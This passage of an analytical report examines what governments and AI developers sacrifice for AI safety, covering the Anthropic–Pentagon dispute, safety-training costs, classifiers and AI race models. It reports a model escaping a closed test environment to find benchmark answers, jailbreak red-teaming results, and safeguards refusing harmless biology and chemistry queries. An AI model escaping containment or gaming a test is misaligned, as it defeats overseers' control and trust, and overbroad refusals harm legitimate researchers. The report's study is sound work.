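American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the source for this history of the dispute. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop a prohibited use by technical means.

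In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

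The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in either of the two prohibited uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

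A supplier's limits can cause trouble even for a customer who doesn't plan to break them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that these limits create operational uncertainty when the military depends on the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander may not have time to call.

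On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon formally applied the label and gave its offices 180 days to remove them.

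### Two courts reached opposite conclusions

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A California judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

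The remaining claim was that officials couldn't trust Anthropic, but the California court concluded that they had wanted to punish it for criticising the government. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The judge found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the label under the second law, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the label 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case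 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but they suggest different reasons for its choice. Let *K* be what the Pentagon gains by being free of the supplier's limits, *R* the safety value it sees in those limits, and *P* anything it gains by punishing a critic. If *M* is the cost of replacing Claude, including any lost performance, the decision implies that

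$$K + P - R \ge M.$$

If the appeals court is right about the motive, *P* could be zero. If it was zero, the Pentagon valued freedom from the limits more than their safety value, by at least what it gave up by switching. If the California court is right, *P* may have been large enough to explain the whole decision, and we learn little about how much the Pentagon values control.

Either way, *R* may have been small because officials thought that the law and the department's own policies already prevented the two uses. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they would reject a safety measure that gave them new protection. But they were willing to give up a leading model to avoid a restriction that, by their own account, wouldn't have stopped anything they wanted to do.

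### What replaced Claude, and at what cost

The Pentagon moved to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. By September 10, it had moved about 90% of its classified work, including the work on Maven, a military intelligence system run by the software company Palantir, and Michael told reporters he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had already run out by then, which suggests that Claude was harder to remove than officials had expected. For unclassified work, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini and serves about three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

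The government has not published what the switch cost. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said in October that the replacement had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had led the dispute and Palantir sells to the Pentagon. If they are right, *M* was little more than the cost of the migration, so the Pentagon sacrificed little.

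One anonymous official was less positive, telling Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Most of this twelvefold difference probably has little to do with the choice of model. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox, and a government version of Claude with the same restrictions would have been slow too.

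The Pentagon may still have given up some performance. By Raschka's measure, Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model in December, and Claude models had also been the first to reach the scores that Kimi and Ergo later matched. A buyer that excludes Anthropic therefore also lags in capability, though the lag may be short and may end whenever a competitor takes the lead. Michael defended the switch on similar grounds, arguing that it had been a mistake to rely on any single model because the leader changes so often.

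Hegseth knew about these competitors when he made his threat, and had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But in April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. This fits the conditions reading well, since the government gave up Claude where it could replace it but kept working with Anthropic where it probably couldn't.

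The dispute also hurt Anthropic, which told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company therefore valued the limits highly, whether on principle or for its reputation, although it could not have known in February exactly how harsh the government's response would be.

### The June withdrawal and foreign buyers

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, another part of the government cut off foreigners who wanted to keep using it. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, lasted until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the order as part of a wider change. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government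 access to top models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government then persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

Foreign buyers had good reason to worry about another cut-off, but that worry doesn't by itself justify using a weaker model every day. Suppose an open-weight model costs a company 10% of the value it gets from AI. If the company uses the open-weight model all year, it loses 10%. If it uses a closed model and keeps the open-weight one ready as a backup, it loses 10% only during a cut-off. With one 19-day cut-off a year, that comes to

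$$10\% \times \frac{19}{365} \approx 0.5\%,$$

plus the cost of keeping the backup ready. The backup is the better choice unless keeping it ready costs more than 9.5% or the company expects a much longer cut-off. A company that uses the weaker model every day probably has some other reason as well, such as confidentiality or price.

The United States may also have gained little security from the withdrawal. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote two weeks later that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful offensive AI away from malicious users. Anyone could download an open-weight model that was several months behind. The order may have delayed malicious users for some of those months, but it also gave allies a reason to build or download models that Washington can't switch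 off.

The pre-release framework comes closer to a safety tax, because testing before release could delay a model but make it safer. A full 30-day wait would delay public access by about a third of the lag that Kimi's users accepted in December, or not at all if the developer needed those 30 days anyway. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell how long any model has waited or what officials tested it for.

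### Does control over the supplier bring control over the model?

A buyer controls the supplier if the supplier can't cut it off, read its data or dictate how it uses the model. The buyer controls the model's behaviour if the model reliably does what the buyer intends, including in situations nobody tested. The main purpose of a safety tax would be control over behaviour.

The judges in Washington conflated the two. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is sensible, but it applies to any large AI model, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Replacing Claude with them therefore freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's limits without making its AI more predictable.

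Open-weight models give their users almost complete independence from the developer. Users can also fix a model at one version, retrain it and examine its parameters, all of which should help them control its behaviour. But a downloaded model can still behave badly, and the developer can't impose safeguards on anyone once the weights are public. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A military cyber unit might like a model that doesn't refuse such tasks, but a hospital would have to add its own safeguards.

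Sometimes a buyer gets more control over a model's behaviour by giving up some control over the supplier. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic presumably knew more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon did. A buyer that values reliable behaviour might accept a supplier's limit on such uses, much as an airline accepts the manufacturer's maximum speed. The Pentagon could reply that it would rather hear the warning and set the limit itself, which is reasonable if it actually sets one.

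The Pentagon accepts some delay in exchange for more control over how its AI models behave. According to the California court, the department and its cloud providers ran security tests and independent evaluations on every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. If this takes six weeks, the military waits six weeks for each new model so that it knows more about what the model will do. Part of the testing is ordinary quality control, though, and nobody has published how long it takes or how often a model fails.

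To measure how much capability buyers would give up for safer behaviour, we would want to hold their control over the supplier fixed. A ministry might choose between two open-weight models that it can run on the same servers under the same licence. One does 10% more work, but auditors have found that the other is much less likely to deceive its users or exceed its instructions. If the ministry chose the safer model, neither independence nor confidentiality could explain the choice. The Pentagon could provide a similar test with its current suppliers. If a new version of ChatGPT failed the department's behaviour tests and commanders still wanted it, the department could keep using the old version for three more months. It would then be accepting about the same lag as Kimi's users, but for safer behaviour.

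## What AI developers have paid for safety so far

Developers decide how much performance, money or time to give up for safety, and buyers can choose only among the models that result. Developers also bear much of the loss themselves. Their choices are therefore the most direct evidence of willingness to pay a safety tax.

The measured sacrifices for safety range from about 1% more computing to the loss of two-thirds of a model's reasoning score. The largest losses come from academic experiments, where researchers did not have to sell the weakened model. Developers' own figures are much smaller, and most are for safeguards against human misuse.

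### Preventing misuse and aligning the model

Safeguards against misuse stop people from using a model to do harm, for instance by making it refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent. Alignment concerns what the model itself tries to do. A model could refuse every request from a terrorist and still cheat on its tasks or deceive the people who run it.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had problems with both misuse and alignment. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that attack flaws in software, when American and British government researchers asked it to. In August 2026, K3 also escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer to an alignment failure, and teaching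 K3 to refuse dangerous requests would not have fixed it.

Researchers often call both kinds of work "safety alignment", even when they only train a model to refuse harmful questions. To measure how much alignment in the narrower sense reduces performance, a developer could train the same model with and without a technique that makes it cheat less, then compare the two versions. None of the developers' figures below comes from such a comparison. Moonshot reported that false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% with K3 to 8.3% with its successor, which should make the newer model easier to trust. But customers want accurate answers, so Moonshot would have had reason to make this improvement even if it didn't care about alignment.

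### How much reasoning does safety training cost?

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax. In Anthropic's early experiments, alignment noticeably reduced performance in small models but reduced it little or not at all in large ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other researchers found RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Those results are now mostly of historical interest because the leading models have since learned to reason at length before answering.

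*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training damages that reasoning. The researchers trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the experiment, each example contained a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model had scored 40.8% before its developers trained it to reason. In Leike's terms, the development tax was tiny, at ten minutes of training on eight Nvidia chips, but the performance tax was huge, because the safety training more than cancelled the gain from reasoning training.

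Refusals with longer reasoning lowered accuracy less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable for developers who train a model first to reason and then to be safe.

Later work suggests that much of the loss came from crude training methods. Xie and colleagues confirmed the problem on a smaller model, whose accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the same kind of short refusals. They suspected that the examples were too unlike the model's own way of reasoning, so they had the model restate them in its own words before training. Accuracy then fell only to 48.7%. This avoided about three-quarters of the loss but lowered the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%.

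Another remedy is to change less of the model. Training normally adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze each matrix *W* that they wanted to change and added a small correction:

$$W' = W + cBA,$$

where *B* is a single column of numbers, *A* is a single row and *c* is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. On three models, this made refusals about as reliable as full training did and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops on some maths and coding tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

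Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained for safety and reasoning at the same time. Each training step has a direction that improves safety, *g<sub>s</sub>*, and one that improves reasoning, *g<sub>r</sub>*. When the two conflict, their method removes the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

If the reasoning direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−1, 2), the corrected safety step is (0, 2). It still improves safety but no longer undoes progress on reasoning.

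| Experiment | Safety training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Refusals with longer reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | The same refusals, restated by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
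| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | Joint training with corrected steps | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion | Joint training with corrected steps | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The three groups used different tests, so only the before and after scores within a row are comparable. Judging by the last two rows, the tax has almost disappeared, but a test of reasoning alone doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Sun and colleagues also measured these refusals in their 7-billion-parameter model. It refused about 5% of such requests before safety training and about 48% afterwards. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22%, still more than four times the original rate. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because few of their requests look dangerous.

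*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that safety must make a model less useful. This seems right, but it requires a good baseline, and commercial developers rarely release a version of a model without safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the safety tax across languages, creates a baseline by removing the part of an open model's internal representation that controls refusals. If safety training had also damaged the model's reasoning, both versions would share the damage and the comparison would not show it.

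These experiments are not evidence of willingness to pay, because researchers lose nothing when a test model gets worse at maths. If a company had to choose between the methods in the first and last rows of the table, its choice would show only that it preferred the better one.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot did release the weaker version of a model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

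It then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download.

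The safety tax is what legitimate users lost, rather than the 9.5-point drop itself. Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at attacks, so the lower score is a benefit when the user is an attacker. But some legitimate users would have used the model to find flaws in their own software, and the removal may also have made it worse at ordinary coding. Maier describes no comparison of the two versions there. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so any loss in coding ability still left it competitive.

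The benefit may also be smaller than 9.5 points. According to Constantin, Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. An attacker who can choose between the two models has therefore lost only 4.8 points, the difference between 90.5% and 85.7%. This fits Moonshot's stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company wanted to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with an open release. It did not promise to make the model safe in absolute terms.

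Removing data makes particular sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing, while restoring a missing skill takes suitable data and more computing. The removal might also limit the damage if K3.1 Pro ever escaped a test environment as K3 did, since it would be slightly worse at hacking, though there is no reason to think it would be less inclined to escape.

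### The falling cost of classifiers

A developer that keeps its weights private can instead check each conversation as it happens. Anthropic does this with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat. Nobody found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

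The prototype's full cost is a rough upper limit on what Anthropic was willing to pay for the extra protection, at least while it expected to find something cheaper.

The next version cut the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computing cost and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic called the additional cost "minimal", but its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) said the same overhead and refusals had made the system less practical to deploy. These drawbacks probably looked worse once engineers knew how to avoid them.

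Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company avoided most of the extra computing that its defense against jailbreaks required. Anthropic first built a classifier that read both sides of a conversation together. It more than halved successful jailbreaks but increased computing by 50%. The company then added a probe that reads signals the model has already computed while producing its answer, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more thorough check. If the thorough check increases a conversation's computing by 50%, and the probe adds almost nothing and sends on one conversation in 50, the average increase is about 1%.

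The final system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic measured the old and new versions on different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the cost clearly fell a great deal. Protection also improved. In 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. The lower cost therefore doesn't suggest that Anthropic had become less willing to pay for safety.

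An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how much classifiers restrict the users they affect most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, reported that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one. A chemist could therefore face a serious restriction that hardly anyone else notices. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem is the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

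Biologists can have the same difficulty. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences. How much a safeguard hinders legitimate work thus depends on how well the model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, as well as on how cautious its developer wants it to be.

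### Fable, Mythos and the cost of delay

Anthropic has also accepted delay. In April 2026 it sent a preview of Mythos to only about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). General users waited until June 9 for Fable 5, a version with safeguards. That wait of roughly two months was about two-thirds as long as the lag that users of the best open-weight model accepted in December.

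Anthropic said at the launch that it had spent those months improving the safeguards until they were strong enough for a general release, but that they were still stricter than ideal. Users soon found that Fable 5 refused even basic biology questions, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026).

Anthropic chose between two kinds of safety tax. It could release Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier or, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, hold the model back until researchers had built a more precise one. It preferred to release the model in June and refine the classifier afterwards. By August it had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable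 5's biology safeguards*.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so comparing them shows unusually well how much the safeguards reduce performance. In September Anthropic published scores for both versions of the 5.1 model. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because unrelated tasks sometimes triggered its cybersecurity safeguards. When this happens, a weaker Claude model takes over the task. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin.

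*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post about the first release, argues that unrestricted Mythos is the wrong baseline. Anthropic was never going to offer Mythos to everybody, so the real alternative for most customers was using the weaker model, Opus, all the time. That comparison is right for a customer deciding whether to pay for Fable. But an estimate of what Anthropic gave up has to start from unrestricted Mythos, which the company could have sold to everyone.

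The loss may be small on average. About 5% of queries go back to Opus, according to a guess in the post. If an answer from Opus is worth 80% as much as one from Fable, the average user loses 1% of the value (0.05 × 20%). A security researcher with 60% of queries diverted would lose 12%. Anthropic reduces this loss by letting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

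This arrangement meets all three requirements of the conditions reading, because Anthropic could name the threats, had a usable substitute in Opus, and could limit the safeguards to a few subjects. The same approach would work less well if the danger came from Mythos's own aims, because alignment is harder to limit to particular uses.

### Which payments were voluntary?

The April restriction came before the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, so the order can't explain it. It is harder to tell whether some of the later safeguards were voluntary. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Anthropic may have wanted that classifier anyway, but it also needed to get its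 product back on sale.

Moonshot was under pressure from two governments. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and a week before the release of K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware. The proposal probably came too late to explain the removal, because Moonshot had to decide what to leave out before it finished training the model. Moonshot may still have expected such rules, or hoped that visible restraint would help its reputation in Washington. No known law in force required the removal, so it looks more voluntary than Fable's July classifier.

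Side benefits complicate both cases. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable also declined requests related to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. Anthropic may think it dangerous to help less careful developers catch up, but these restrictions also protect its business from competitors. Any sales the restrictions cost are therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic would pay for safety alone.

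The limited preview may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Mythos Preview was about twice as expensive as the models that replaced it, so the 150 organisations paid more per query than ordinary customers would have. Anthropic might have wanted a small trial anyway, for commercial reasons.

The weapons classifiers are better evidence of willingness to pay for safety. A customer who uses Claude to write reports gets no direct benefit from a system that blocks questions about nerve agents, and would rather avoid the extra cost and the occasional mistaken refusal. Anthropic also benefits in other ways, such as a lower risk of lawsuits and scandal, but customer demand can't explain its spending on the classifiers the way it can explain spending on RLHF or more accurate answers.

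### Weaker promises, continuing payments

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Two of the best-known frameworks became more permissive as competition increased. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

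In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

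Both changes support the rivalry reading, because each company made its future sacrifices depend more on what its competitors do. Yet Anthropic kept making sacrifices for safety. In May 2025 it had activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. In April 2026, two months after dropping the commitment to pause, it kept Mythos from the general public.

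Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause lasting years while competitors caught up and took its customers. By contrast, the Mythos delay lasted about two months, and the newest classifiers require about 1% more computing. A company can consistently accept small, limited sacrifices and refuse to promise a large, open-ended one. But a change of policy is weaker evidence than an actual refusal to pause. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, or whether it would still pause under the new one if it found something alarming enough.

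It is also hard to show that competition led a developer to sacrifice less for safety in any particular case. Better engineering made the classifiers cheaper. Anthropic may have loosened Fable's biology safeguards because it had built a more precise classifier, because biologists were complaining, or because it feared losing them to a competitor. Comparing the share of truly dangerous biology requests that Fable blocked before and after August would help separate these explanations. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic sacrificed less for the same protection, but if it fell, the company decided to accept more risk.

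The commitment Anthropic dropped would have mattered most for alignment. A developer can deal with many kinds of misuse by adding a classifier or restricting access. If the model's own aims are unsafe, these measures may not be enough, and the developer may have to stop using the model or training its successors until somebody finds a solution.

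## Does protection shared with rivals attract the same payment?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own, it argued that less careful developers would keep going. A government that removes a risky telecom supplier has less of this problem, because its own networks become safer even if its rivals do nothing. A careful AI developer, by contrast, also protects rivals that make no sacrifice themselves, and it is still exposed to their mistakes.

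Sovereignty spending could therefore be a misleading guide to a safety tax even if governments fear both dangers equally.

### The same danger, private or shared

Suppose two rivals each run an AI system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100. A second catastrophe would add nothing to the loss. Either rival can pay a safety tax that makes its own system completely safe. If neither pays, the chance of a catastrophe is

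$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%,$$

so each expects to lose 9.75.

A rival that pays alone cuts the chance to 5%, which is worth 4.75 to it. If the other has already paid, paying cuts the chance from 5% to zero, which is worth 5. If both pay, each is better off by 9.75, before subtracting the tax. With a tax of 7, each rival's expected cost, including the tax, is:

| | The other pays | The other doesn't pay |
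|---|---|---|
| It pays | 7 | 12 |
| It doesn't pay | 5 | 9.75 |

Each rival expects to lose less by not paying, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse, and each expects to lose 9.75, although each would lose only 7 if both paid. The same thing happens at any tax between 5 and 9.75.

Suppose that a foreign supplier exposes one of these governments to a 9.75% chance of losing 100, and that nobody else shares the danger. The government would pay up to 9.75 to remove the supplier. Even if we saw it pay 7 to do so, it would not pay a safety tax of 7, although it values both kinds of protection in the same way.

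The gap grows with the number of rivals. If five rivals with equally risky systems share the same total risk of 9.75%, acting alone is worth only about 1.9 to each. The gap shrinks if one system is much more dangerous than the others. The owner of a system with a 9% risk, facing a rival with a 1% risk, would pay up to 8.9 to act alone.

A binding agreement would also close the gap, since each of the two rivals would pay up to 9.75 if its payment secured the other's. Sovereignty spending may therefore be a better guide to what governments would pay under an agreement they trusted than to what they would pay alone. A government can impose such an arrangement on its own companies, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a race is hard to regulate beyond a state's borders. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact that needs no outside enforcer. The lagging country gives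 up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### What racing adds

The two rivals in the example lose nothing but the tax when they pay. In a race, paying can also mean losing.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

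Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team also has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut just makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

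up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose full safety. More information can make things worse: if the two teams with *e* = 1 learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single winner, that the most capable team is certain to win if all teams are equally careful, and that teams cannot make treaties. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the risk that a careless losing team causes one.

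In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed two of these assumptions. They let luck affect who wins, which generally makes the race safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. They also let the loser's safety affect the risk, as it would if both states carried out dangerous tests. Each state then benefits from the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. If the loser's safety affects the risk as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose only 55% as much safety as when only the winner's safety matters (unless they would have chosen the maximum). So the free-riding in the two-rival example also makes a race more dangerous.

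In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate how much of the problem comes from shared harm and how much from the race itself, using a model of three AI labs. Each lab gains commercially from arriving first but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. In the starting scenario, racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing labs may devote to making AI more capable would cut this to 6%. Removing only the commercial contest would cut it to 12%, and keeping the contest but making each lab count all the danger it creates would cut it to 33%.

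On these figures, the contest matters more than the shared harm, though each makes the other worse. But when Gan lowers the starting risk to 25%, shared harm accounts for slightly more than half of the problem on average. Both starting figures are other people's judgements about a hypothetical future. The model also leaves out what the labs earn from customers in the meantime, and it doesn't let them adjust their spending on safety. The finding about acting alone is more relevant here. If one lab slows to the speed the common rule would set, its two rivals slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

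In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company that joins still has to wonder whether the others will accept the safety tax, although audits could make it easier to find out.

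People seem to respond to rivals roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a government, but a minister losing a real race may also feel more pressure. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

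### When cheaper safety buys more speed

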